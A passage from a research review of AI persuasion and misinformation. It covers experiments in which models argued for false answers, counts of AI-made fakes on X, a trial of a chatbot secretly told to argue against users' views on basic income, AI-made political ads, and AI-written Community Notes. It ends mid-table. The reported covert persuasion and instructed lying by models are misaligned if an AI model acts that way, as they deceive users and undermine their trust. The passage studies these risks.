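| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 | 15.1 | 41% | 22% |
| Paid humans | 7.8 | 7.8 | 26% | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 8.3 | 17.5 | 34% | 23% |

Measured in percentage points, persuaders changed quiz accuracy at least as much when they argued for falsehood as when they argued for the truth. But most people already knew the answer, so there were more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. As a share of the answers it could change, every persuader did better with the truth. Measured in odds, Claude's two effects were about equal, since it roughly doubled the odds of a right answer when it argued for the truth and roughly halved them when it argued against it. None of these measures is the correct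 one, and whether the quiz shows a truth advantage depends on how one allows for what people already knew.

The quiz takers became harder to fool as the quiz went on. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success in arguing for right answers hardly changed. After people had remained at least 80% sure of a right answer despite Claude's arguments, their agreement with Claude on later questions dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues had warned quiz takers that their partner's input might not be helpful, and every wrong answer cost them money.

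### When the assistant is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four further experiments on how people treat an assistant that keeps giving bad advice. The experiments used 30 tricky questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One asks whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone drops a rock from a floating canoe into the water. It falls, because the rock displaces its weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its volume once it sinks.

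Participants first answered every question and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, which was assigned an answer to defend and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, it defended only right answers, only wrong answers or, in Experiments 1 and 2, a mixture. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. This table gives the share of people who switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

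| Experiment | People's starting confidence | Told the right answers? | Advisor had always been right | Advisor had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | 48% |

Experiment 3 was the hardest test for the advisor, because it had to talk people out of correct answers they were nearly certain of. Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row still succeeded 48% of the time. The 10-point gap between it and the advisor that had always been right could be due to chance, but there was clearly no penalty for being wrong. With feedback, the success rate of the advisor that had been wrong fell to 21%. But feedback did not protect people who were unsure of the answer, since 61% of them in the first experiment still followed an advisor they had seen fail four times.

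People noticed some of the errors. During the first four conversations in Experiments 2 and 3, they resisted false arguments more than true ones even without feedback, but they didn't conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to blame the advisor. Trust also started high, so a good record could raise it only slightly, and a bad record lowered it only when feedback confirmed the mistakes. In the first experiment, people who knew that the advisor had often been wrong were as likely to attribute this to honest mistakes as to instructions to mislead.

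In Liu's quiz, people did grow more skeptical of Claude. The difference may be explained by the money at stake, the warning, or the length of the quiz, which gave people ten chances to catch the persuader out instead of five. Participants in Jones's experiments earned nothing extra for correct answers, and most were US psychology students. Ordinary use is closer to the conditions without feedback, because people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know and nobody marks the answers afterwards.

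### Confidence and the truth advantage

Jones and colleagues measured the truth advantage by combining the conversations in which the advisor's record could not be confused with the truth of its current answer. In 677 of these, people initially disagreed with the model, which won 81% when it argued for a right answer and 71% when it argued for a wrong one.

The advantage was concentrated among confident people. In the fitted statistical model, it was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Confidence protected people mainly when they were right. Between 50% and 90% confidence, the advisor's predicted success fell from 82% to 60% against people whose first answer was correct, but only from 83% to 77% against people whose first answer was wrong. People who are confidently right probably have reasons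 that hold up when challenged, while people who are confidently wrong may discover flaws in theirs.

This defense is limited because participants gave only 21% of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. The questions were chosen to be misleading, so people may do better on everyday subjects.

In the fourth experiment, some people talked with GPT-5 and others with a human participant assigned an answer to argue for. In the last conversation, the human persuaders won 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 won 78% and 63% of the time, respectively. The advantage of arguing for the truth was 32 points for humans, which was statistically significant, and 15 points for GPT-5, which narrowly missed significance. The difference between these two advantages could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't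 establish that truth helps humans more than models.

There are reasons to think the gap is real, though. Human persuaders did worst, winning 26% of the time, when they argued for a false answer they had earlier rejected. Some of the human truth advantage may therefore come from the difficulty of lying well. GPT-4.5 sometimes struggled to lie too. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, but the model had to argue for day 5, and in 54% of those conversations it gave up and admitted the right answer. When the researchers removed every conversation in which a model gave up, the overall truth advantage shrank slightly and narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, though the researchers had by then dropped the sourdough question. If newer models are better at sticking to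 a false answer, one source of the truth advantage will disappear.

### Short messages

Nicolas Fay and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with short written messages. *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026) describes their four experiments with 4,607 people. Writers tried to convince readers of a claim in two experiments and to attract attention in the other two. For each goal, humans wrote the messages in one experiment and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, wrote them in the other. The researchers told some writers to use information they believed to be true and others to use information they believed to be false, and let the rest choose. Other participants then rated the messages.

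Truthful messages were more persuasive and more interesting in all four experiments, and readers said they were more likely to share them. False messages often made people believe the claim less. Readers found GPT-3.5's messages more persuasive than those written by humans, especially when it was told to be truthful. Writers who were free to choose mostly told the truth. Writers competing for attention were slightly less truthful, but did not benefit from it.

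However, positive emotion and the chance to interact with others mattered more than truth when people wanted to share a message. That fits the earlier suggestion that people pass on striking claims for social reasons, and it means a cheerful falsehood might spread well. The sharing was hypothetical.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What was true or false | Format | Did truth help? |
|---|---|---|---|
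| Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*) | The evidence | Conversation | No |
| Liu and colleagues | The answer | Short chat on each question | Depends on the measure |
| Jones and colleagues, conversations | The answer | Conversation | Only for confident people |
| Jones and colleagues, hints | The answer | One line with no reasons | No |
| Fay and colleagues | The information used | Short message | Yes |

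In another condition of Jones's third experiment, some people saw only a hint, a line stating the supposedly correct answer. Fewer people followed these hints (17%) than followed the advisor in a conversation (42%), and true hints worked no better than false ones.

Permission to lie has different effects from an order to lie. Fay's writers in the false condition had to use information they thought was false, so they couldn't add an invented detail to a mostly accurate argument. GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the model that argued for conspiracy theories with its safeguards removed could do this. A persuader who can choose whether to lie has more arguments available than an honest one, so only a penalty for being caught could make lying a disadvantage. An order to lie rules out the honest arguments, and the messages may be poor for that reason alone.

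How much a persuader can mislead without lying depends on the subject. In Jones's conversations, persuaders who made misleading statements almost always made outright false ones too. Few true facts suggest that a doubling starter is half-grown on day 5. Many true facts about a conspiracy theory or a tax policy can support a wrong conclusion, so Costello and colleagues' model could mislead without lying. An instruction to use only accurate claims should therefore limit a persuader more on a physics question than on a political one, though these studies did not test that.

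Listeners also need a way to check claims. A confident and correct person can work through an argument about the canoe and find the mistake, but almost nobody can check a figure about hospital waiting times during a chat. The bare hints gave people nothing to check, which may be why truth made no difference there. Fay's readers had a short message with a few claims, so one implausible claim would stand out more than it would among 25. Listeners in a conversation can ask questions, but the persuader can answer them with more claims.

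The persuader's skill may also matter. Jones and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and others, in which better debaters weakened the truth advantage when only one side presented its case. GPT-3.5 is older and weaker than the models in the quiz and advisor experiments, and people writing short messages have little practice at persuasion, so Fay's result may partly reflect persuaders who lacked the skill to make false claims as convincing as true ones.

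Fay's finding that people prefer to share true messages is also compatible with the Twitter data, in which false claims got more retweets. The Twitter data contain only falsehoods that had already attracted attention, while Fay's experiments compared the average true message with the average false one, all newly written. Even if the average invented claim is duller and less convincing than the average true one, the best few invented claims can still spread further than anything true.

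## How far AI-made falsehoods reach people outside experiments

Outside experiments, there is more evidence about how many people see AI-made falsehoods than about whether they believe them, and the least about whether they act on them. Researchers have counted billions of views of AI-made fakes and measured belief mostly in surveys, but they know very little about what people did after seeing the fakes.

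### AI-made posts on X

The best counts come from Community Notes, the successor to the Birdwatch pilot. X now shows a volunteer's note to everyone only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected the 82,076 misleading posts that received such a public note between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to read the notes and counted a post as AI-made if at least one public note referred to AI-generated material, which gave 6,024 posts, or 7.3%.

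X displayed the 82,076 posts more than 168 billion times. The AI-made posts averaged about 2.8 million views each, 40% more than the others, and received 10% of all views in the dataset. A view is one display on one screen, whether or not anyone read or believed the post.

Misleading AI-made posts on X got 40% more views and 48% more likes than other misleading posts, but only 17% more reposts, which works out to about 17% fewer reposts per view. After adjustment for topic, tone, type of media and account size, they got 12% more views and 16% more reposts, so the rate per view was almost the same. Being AI-made therefore doesn't seem to make people much more likely to repost a misleading post they see. X showed the AI-made posts to more people, perhaps because its ranking rewards likes, but reposts also bring views, and the two effects can't be separated in this data.

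The accounts that posted AI-made fakes had 596,000 followers on average, compared with 882,000 for accounts that posted other misleading material, and were about 16 months newer. Where the researchers could estimate an account's political leaning from the public figures it followed, the accounts that posted AI-made fakes were somewhat further to the right.

About 19% of the AI-made posts were entertainment, compared with 10% of the others. Politics made up 39% compared with 47%, and health 4% compared with 11%. A language model rated how plausible each post would seem to a general audience, and it gave a low rating to 77% of the AI-made posts and 62% of the others. Nobody asked the viewers themselves, but these results suggest that the typical AI-made fake with a public note is an eye-catching picture or clip that people like without necessarily believing it is real.

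Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) found a higher share in *The Synthetic Media Shift*. They used notes up to January 2026, including those X had not made public, and kept only those about pictures or videos, which left about 152,000 pairs of a note and a post. Software sorted the pairs using a keyword search of the note and two judgments from an AI model that saw the post, the picture or video, and the note. The last two columns of the table show how over-represented each kind was among viral posts, meaning the top 1% each month by likes, reposts and replies. A value of 1 means no over-representation.

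| Kind of misleading post | Share of noted images | Share of noted videos | Viral ratio, images | Viral ratio, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real material with a false caption | 60.2% | 75.6% | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% | 1.56 | 1.25 |

In a month when AI made 16% of the noted images, a ratio of 1.56 means it made about 25% of the viral ones. Real photographs with false descriptions, which are the easiest to make, remained by far the most common, but AI-generated images were catching up. The researchers found 1,524 AI-generated images for 2023 and 5,520 for 2025, while the number of edited images hardly grew. Increases often followed the release of new image and video generators.

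Part of the gap between 7.3% and these figures comes from posts with no picture or video. Leaving those out of the Drolsbach data raises the AI share to about 9%. The later period explains more of it. Drolsbach and colleagues also relied on the wording of notes, so they would have missed many posts with AI-generated images. In the newer dataset, about 40% of the notes on such images didn't explicitly mention AI.

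Neither dataset can include a fake that nobody noticed. When Chrysidis and colleagues gave several detection systems only the images, Gemma 3, which had helped to label the posts, recognized 82% of the AI-generated images from early 2023 but 62% of those from late 2025. If people are also getting worse at spotting them, the counts increasingly cover only the clumsier fakes, and the low plausibility ratings may apply only to the fakes that people notice.

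The larger gap in the Community Notes data is written text. Volunteers can point to a building that doesn't match satellite photographs, but they can seldom tell that a language model wrote a paragraph. Only 13% of the AI-made posts in the Drolsbach data had no picture or video attached. The fluent arguments that persuaded people in the conversation experiments are therefore almost absent from these counts, which can't be used to estimate how common such arguments are.

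Ordinary mislabeling matters less. When the researchers checked 600 posts by hand, they agreed with 91% of the AI labels on images and 87% of those on videos. Allowing for errors in both directions, the true AI share of noted images is probably between 15% and 21%. Selection also inflates the AI share in the Drolsbach data, because raters agree more readily on notes about AI fakes than on other notes. Posts with AI-generated videos received an agreed note 36% of the time, compared with about 30% for other misleading videos.

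*When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025), a smaller study of Reddit, found a much larger advantage for AI-made falsehoods. It grouped 5,660 posts from five forums into about 1,800 cascades. Those that its software flagged as both misleading and AI-generated averaged 27 posts, compared with 2.6 for those flagged only as misleading. This evidence is weak because the software that flagged misleading titles agreed with human judgment only about 80% of the time, and one of the five forums was devoted to deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people). The study also found that these cascades were very deep, but that follows from its method. Where Reddit recorded no source for a repost, the researchers attached it to the previous post in time, which turns almost any cascade into a single chain.

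### Whether people believe AI-written fakes more

The largest test of whether people believe fake news found little difference between AI-written and human-written fakes. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. Each person read eight short news items about the war in Ukraine. People had written four of them and GPT-4o had produced the other four, and each set contained two real and two fake items. The prompt gave GPT-4o a headline and asked it to write a similar one with some text and a picture. Participants learned which items were AI-generated only at the end.

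People judged 57% of the real items and 34% of the fake ones to be mostly or completely real. They judged 47% of the AI items and 44% of the human ones to be real. They were willing to share 34% of the real items and 26% of the fake ones, with a difference of only 2 points between AI and human items. The pattern was the same in countries bordering Russia or Ukraine and elsewhere. People with more education and better scores on a short reasoning test separated real from fake more clearly, but they also rated AI and human items alike.

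GPT-4o rewrote falsehoods that people had already thought of, so the experiment tested its wording and pictures. It didn't test whether a model can find a new falsehood that catches on, which matters more for spread. The results are consistent with AI making fakes of ordinary quality at lower cost, which would increase the supply of falsehoods without making them much more infectious. The experiment also measured only hypothetical willingness to share, and all the items concerned one war, about which many Europeans were already on guard.

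### Against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the human persuaders a lot of help in the experiments in which AI out-persuaded canvassers and debaters. Participants earned about £12 an hour and chatted by text for about 14 minutes about a British policy proposal with a partner who might be a person or an AI. The researchers measured the change in participants' agreement with the proposal on a 100-point scale, compared with a group that had an unrelated chat.

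The human persuaders included 87 people selected from 1,154 online workers through a four-round tournament. Another 56 were competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Others were canvassers from a British fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

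| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

No individual human beat the AI's average by more than chance could explain. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group.

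In the last experiment, the researchers also measured one kind of behavior, charitable giving. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' company had raised money for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The money was real, but the sum was small and participants had only just received it.

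In September 2026, the researchers recontacted all participants. About two-thirds of the people in the opinion experiments answered again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be zero. The researchers found no remaining effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Attempts to change a vote or a donation would therefore work better shortly before the decision.

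Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most studies of persuasive AI require participants to see the AI's messages, as these paid conversations did, and do not examine whether people consider such outreach legitimate.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The closest thing to a test in ordinary life came in the summer of 2026. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email to use it. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. After giving people four weeks to get used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

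The first group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally, such as in talk about jobs or taxes. The second group used the same chatbot without the instructions. The third group also used the chatbot without the instructions, but at the end each person had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions on it and because it relates to many everyday subjects.

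After eight weeks, the covert chatbot had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The open conversation moved opinion about ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers also treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal. Covert argument shifted the hypothetical vote by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The 1-point shift could be zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7. Both shifts are based on survey answers, not real votes.

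### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Some of the gap arose because many people in the covert group never heard the covert argument. They had about 65 conversations each, and basic income came up in about 3.4% of them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home screen. At the end, 40% still had not encountered it.

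The researchers estimated the effect on people who heard the argument because they were in the covert group. They made another estimate for the quarter of participants who had used the chatbot for a suitable conversation in the 24 hours before the final survey. Together, the two estimates divide the gap into parts.

| Who and when | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the covert group | 0.034 |
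| Those who heard the argument because of it | 0.068 |
| The same, with a suitable conversation in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| One open conversation, measured straight afterwards | 0.36 |

Failure to reach people accounts for a factor of two, and fading probably accounts for about another two. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from the difference between mentioning basic income in passing and making a real argument about it. In conversations that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. The estimate in the third row is the least certain, because people who happened to discuss money the day before may differ from the rest, and it falls to 0.087 when the window widens to a week.

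The difference in length comes from whether people agreed to discuss the topic. Someone who accepts a conversation about basic income, even for pay, will read several paragraphs about it, while someone who wants help with a household budget will tolerate a sentence or two. Secrecy in itself gave no advantage, since the open chatbot still persuaded people even though they rated it as far more intent on persuading them.

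People also rarely talk about politics with chatbots in everyday use. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 US conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote. On the researchers' own service, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, so a covert persuader would have had even fewer chances to influence people on those subjects.

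The comparison favors the open conversation in one respect, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. They had planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it when the covert effect proved so small. An earlier trial on the same service suggests what they might have found. Participants paid to discuss social media with a chatbot that favored it were still more positive about it three weeks later, with 60% of the effect left. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, it would still be about six times the covert effect after three weeks. If it faded as much as the opinion changes in the British experiments did over five to ten months, it would end up at about 0.05, not far above the covert chatbot's 0.034.

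Repetition did not make up for brevity in this trial. The weekly surveys showed no build-up of the effect over time. People whose earlier habits gave the chatbot the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further. Even they heard only about two arguments in eight weeks, so the trial provides little evidence about a chatbot that argues with someone every day.

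Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that persuasive AI poses to democracies. That seems right for an outside campaigner, who has to find people willing to talk, but a company that already has the users could change more answers. Suppose a campaign invites a million voters to talk politics with an AI, and they accept at the rate of 73 in 8,000 reported earlier. About 9,100 conversations take place, and a shift of 21 points changes some 1,900 answers. If a company secretly instructs a chatbot with a million users and moves them by 1 point, it changes 10,000 answers, though given the margin of error the true number could be anywhere from zero to 37,000. Open conversation may therefore have less effect in total, even though it shifts each participant far more.

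That 1 point could be too high or too low for a real company. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and the added economics features created openings that ordinary users wouldn't have had. People would probably have been harder to persuade on a subject where they had firmer views. On the other hand, a company could push harder than the researchers, who told the chatbot to be restrained, did no extra training to make it persuasive, and had warned participants that they might meet persuasive material.

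Pushing harder would make the attempt easier to notice, and users noticed even this one. Compared with people who had the unmodified chatbot, they rated it about 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for being biased and trying to persuade them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it significantly less during the trial, but they were being paid to keep using it. Velez and colleagues add that a covert instruction has to show up in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could catch it by sending the same questions repeatedly and watching for changes in the answers.

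### The 2026 midterm elections

The US midterms of November 2026 were the first American elections in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political ads, had found less than $50,000 of it in 2024. In late May 2026, the group reported at least $19.7 million for the new cycle (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By early September, spending had reached just under $80 million, for 164 ads (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026), and by October 11 it was more than $137 million, for 220 videos (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). After the vote, Deck reported a total of $187 million, with 90% of the ads from Republican-affiliated groups (*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*,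 2026).

The $80 million counted by early September was less than 3% of all political advertising spending, which had already reached almost $3 billion by August 9, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026).

The project found the ads by following news reports, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and watching for AI visuals in its own ad tracking. It calls its figures an undercount. Some of the growth since May may reflect a wider search, because the May report mentions watching only for deepfakes and the September report adds other AI visuals.

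More than 70% of the 220 videos carried no notice of AI use. The true proportion is probably higher, because a search for disclaimers misses ads without them. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026), who work on the count, attribute the gaps in disclosure to a patchwork of state laws.

Ads made with AI aren't necessarily false. Some used it in place of stock footage, such as a handshake, while others showed invented events. In the Texas Senate race, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign ran an ad showing an AI-generated version of Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a made-up speech on God and gender. The counts include both kinds of ad, so the $187 million measures the use of AI rather than deception.

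Disclosing that an ad is AI-made might inform viewers without making the ad less effective. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 points, and it made no difference whether the label credited an AI or a human expert, even though most people believed the label. A label on a fabricated video of a candidate could work differently from one on these written arguments, since it would tell viewers that the event never happened.

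These counts don't show how many votes the ads changed. Campaigns usually advertise where races are close, so comparing places with and without AI ads would not separate the effect of the ads from the reasons for buying them. A campaign could measure the effect by airing an ad in randomly chosen areas and comparing the results with those in other areas. Without such a trial, the best guide is research on ordinary political ads, which finds small effects on how voters see a candidate. Velez and colleagues compare their covert chatbot's effect, a twentieth of a point, to those effects. An AI-made ad that is no more convincing than a filmed one should have about the same effect.

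Conversations with AI might have more effect, if voters took part. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models persuaded better than standard campaign ads. But *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and experiments like these mainly measure acceptance. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns reportedly now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Studies of those conversations could measure both by recording how many people reply and whether the people texted vote differently.

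Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, worries about another effect. He told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to say "I don't know what to believe anymore" and then to believe nothing. Someone who reacts that way might reject genuine recordings as well as fakes, and neither view counts nor tests of whether people believed a fake would measure this effect.

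## Whether AI can bring corrections sooner

A correction helps only the people who see it, and most corrections come late. During the 2022 US midterm elections, professional fact-checkers typically published four days after a false story first appeared, according to research cited in *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). A fast AI writer shortens this delay only if drafting is the slow step. X's Community Notes is the best place to find out, because X publishes the notes and ratings as open data and has let AI systems write notes alongside volunteers since September 2025.

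### How a note reaches the public

Volunteers on X earn the right to write notes by rating other people's. A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short explanation with links to sources. At first only other volunteers can see the note, and they rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which X counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. X's software recalculates every note's score about once an hour. If a note scores high enough, X holds it for 30 to 60 minutes and then shows it to everyone under the post. The rest stay hidden, most of them with the status "needs more ratings".

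The rule that usual opponents must agree stops the larger political camp from publishing whatever it likes. To apply it, the software treats each rating as a sum:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

The software estimates all these numbers from past ratings, so it infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom, not from anyone's stated politics. Suppose that raters in two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1 and that all of them would give an average note 0.4. If everyone rates a new note 1, its ratings are 0.6 higher than expected in both camps, so its helpfulness is 0.6 and its slant is 0. If one camp rates it 1 and the other 0, its ratings are 0.6 higher than expected in the first camp and 0.4 lower in the second, which gives a helpfulness of 0.1 and a slant of 0.5. Those values stay the same if 80 of 100 raters belong to the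 first camp. X's main threshold is a helpfulness of 0.40, so this note would fail even though 80% of raters called it helpful.

This strictness seems to keep quality high. In one check of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, reviewers found 97% entirely accurate. But it also means the public sees only about one in ten of the notes volunteers write.

### What a visible note does

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues followed 40,078 posts with proposed notes from March to June 2023. Notes became public on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a weighted combination of posts whose notes never became public, matching their views, likes, replies and reposts up to the moment the note appeared. From the differences that followed, they estimated that a public note reduced new reposts by 46.1%, likes by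 44.1%, replies by 21.9% and views by 13.5% over the next 48 hours.

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a stronger effect. It drew on 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024 and paired each post that displayed a note with a similar one whose note never appeared. Reposts fell by 61.2% after a note became visible. An earlier version, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), reported 62.0%, a figure other researchers often quote.

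The two teams' results are closer than they first appear. For the four months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, Chuai's method gives reductions of 45.6% to 55.2%. The effect grew from about 25% in the program's first month to about 70% in its twenty-first, which raises the average for the longer period.

Neither study is an experiment, so posts whose notes failed may have been less misleading than posts whose notes succeeded, and the two groups might have spread differently even without notes. Both teams checked for this. Slaughter and colleagues repeated their analysis as if each note had arrived an hour earlier and, as they should have, found no effect in that hour. In a randomized test that X ran when it introduced the program, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts.

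A drop of that size in each person's willingness to repost can produce the larger drop in total reposts, because the reduction compounds with each round of reposting. Suppose each repost normally sets off 0.5 more, so 100 direct reposts lead to a total of 200. If everyone becomes 30% less likely to repost, there are 70 direct reposts, each sets off 0.35 more, and the total is about 108, which is 46% fewer.

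Notes shortened chains of reposts more than the fall in reposts alone would explain. Slaughter and colleagues think this is because a note has less influence on the author's own followers than on strangers who see the post further down the chain. The largest reductions came when the note's writer had flagged altered media or misleading satire, which is encouraging for corrections of AI fakes. Notes may also embarrass authors into deleting their posts. Chuai and colleagues estimate that a public note raises the odds of deletion by 94.3%.

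Views, which measure exposure to a claim, fell much less than reposts. The average noted post had 2.73 million views, about 160,000 fewer than it would have had without the note. If those 160,000 are 13.5% of the views the post would otherwise have received after the note appeared, then it already had about 1.7 million views by that time. More than 60% of its views would therefore have come before the correction.

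### How delay shrinks the effect

Counted over a post's whole life, notes cut reposts by only 11.6% in Slaughter's data. The calculation is simple:

cut in total reposts = share of reposts still to come × cut in later reposts.

If a note appears after 80% of a post's reposts have happened and cuts the rest by 46%, it reduces the total by about 9% (0.20 × 46%). An equally persuasive note that appears after only half of the reposts reduces the total by 23%.

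Slaughter and colleagues sorted the posts with notes into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear. The last column is the reduction in total reposts divided by the reduction in reposts after the note appeared.

| Time until the note appeared | Cut in later reposts | Cut in total reposts | Share of reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
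| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

Notes in the slowest group may even have brought their posts more attention. After the note arrived, these posts gained 13.6% more views and 27.0% more replies than the researchers expected without one, although likes and reposts still fell.

In Chuai's data, half of the public notes took more than 18.1 hours to appear, while the average noted post collected half of its first 36 hours of reposts within 6.25 hours. In the 2024 version, only 13.5% of notes appeared before a typical post had reached its halfway point. Notes cut later reposts by 61.2%, but because they arrived so late, they cut total reposts by only 14.9%. The researchers estimated with their model that the total cut would have been 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after its post. Publishing the same notes sooner could therefore more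 than triple the program's effect.

Delay also helps explain why one study found no benefit from notes. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023) examined the two dates on which X made notes visible, first to US users on October 6, 2022 and then to the rest of the world on December 11. If notes worked, retweets and likes of misleading tweets should have fallen relative to those of tweets that volunteers considered accurate, but they did not fall detectably. Tweets whose notes had just qualified for display also got no less engagement than tweets whose notes had just missed qualifying. The researchers concluded that notes might come too late to matter.

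Low coverage is the other half of the explanation. Only about 17% of the posts that Slaughter and colleagues followed got a public note. If those posts lost 11.6% of their reposts and the others lost none, the average loss would be about 2%. The roll-out study also covered the program's first months, when notes had their weakest effect on later reposts. Retweet counts vary so much from post to post that a change of 2% or less would be almost impossible to detect. The comparison of narrow successes with narrow failures should have shown a larger effect, but perhaps one still too small to detect. So notes can clearly slow the posts they appear on while the program makes little difference to misinformation as a whole. An AI system could increase the program's effect by writing notes sooner or on more posts.

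### AI note writers

X admitted the first AI writer on September 2, 2025. AI writers are accounts run by people inside or outside the company. They receive lists of posts that users have questioned and propose notes, which go to the same human raters as everyone else's. X labels their notes as AI-written. A new AI writer has to pass automated quality checks on 50 trial notes before raters see its work. Its daily limit then depends on its success rate, with 50 notes allowed at 10% and 500 at 20%.

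AI's share of Community Notes grew quickly. The Columbia Journalism Review described eight AI accounts that together wrote 5% to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that by mid-November 2025 the top contributor was an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle, with 1,143 notes since the start of September. In May 2026 the news site Indicator put the AI share at half, written by eight bots.

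Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one of these AI writers. From November 2025 to January 2026 it published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether the post needed a note and wrote it. The system declined 29.0% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and 6.9% for lack of evidence. Li and Bakker compared its notes with 1,332 notes people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

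| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
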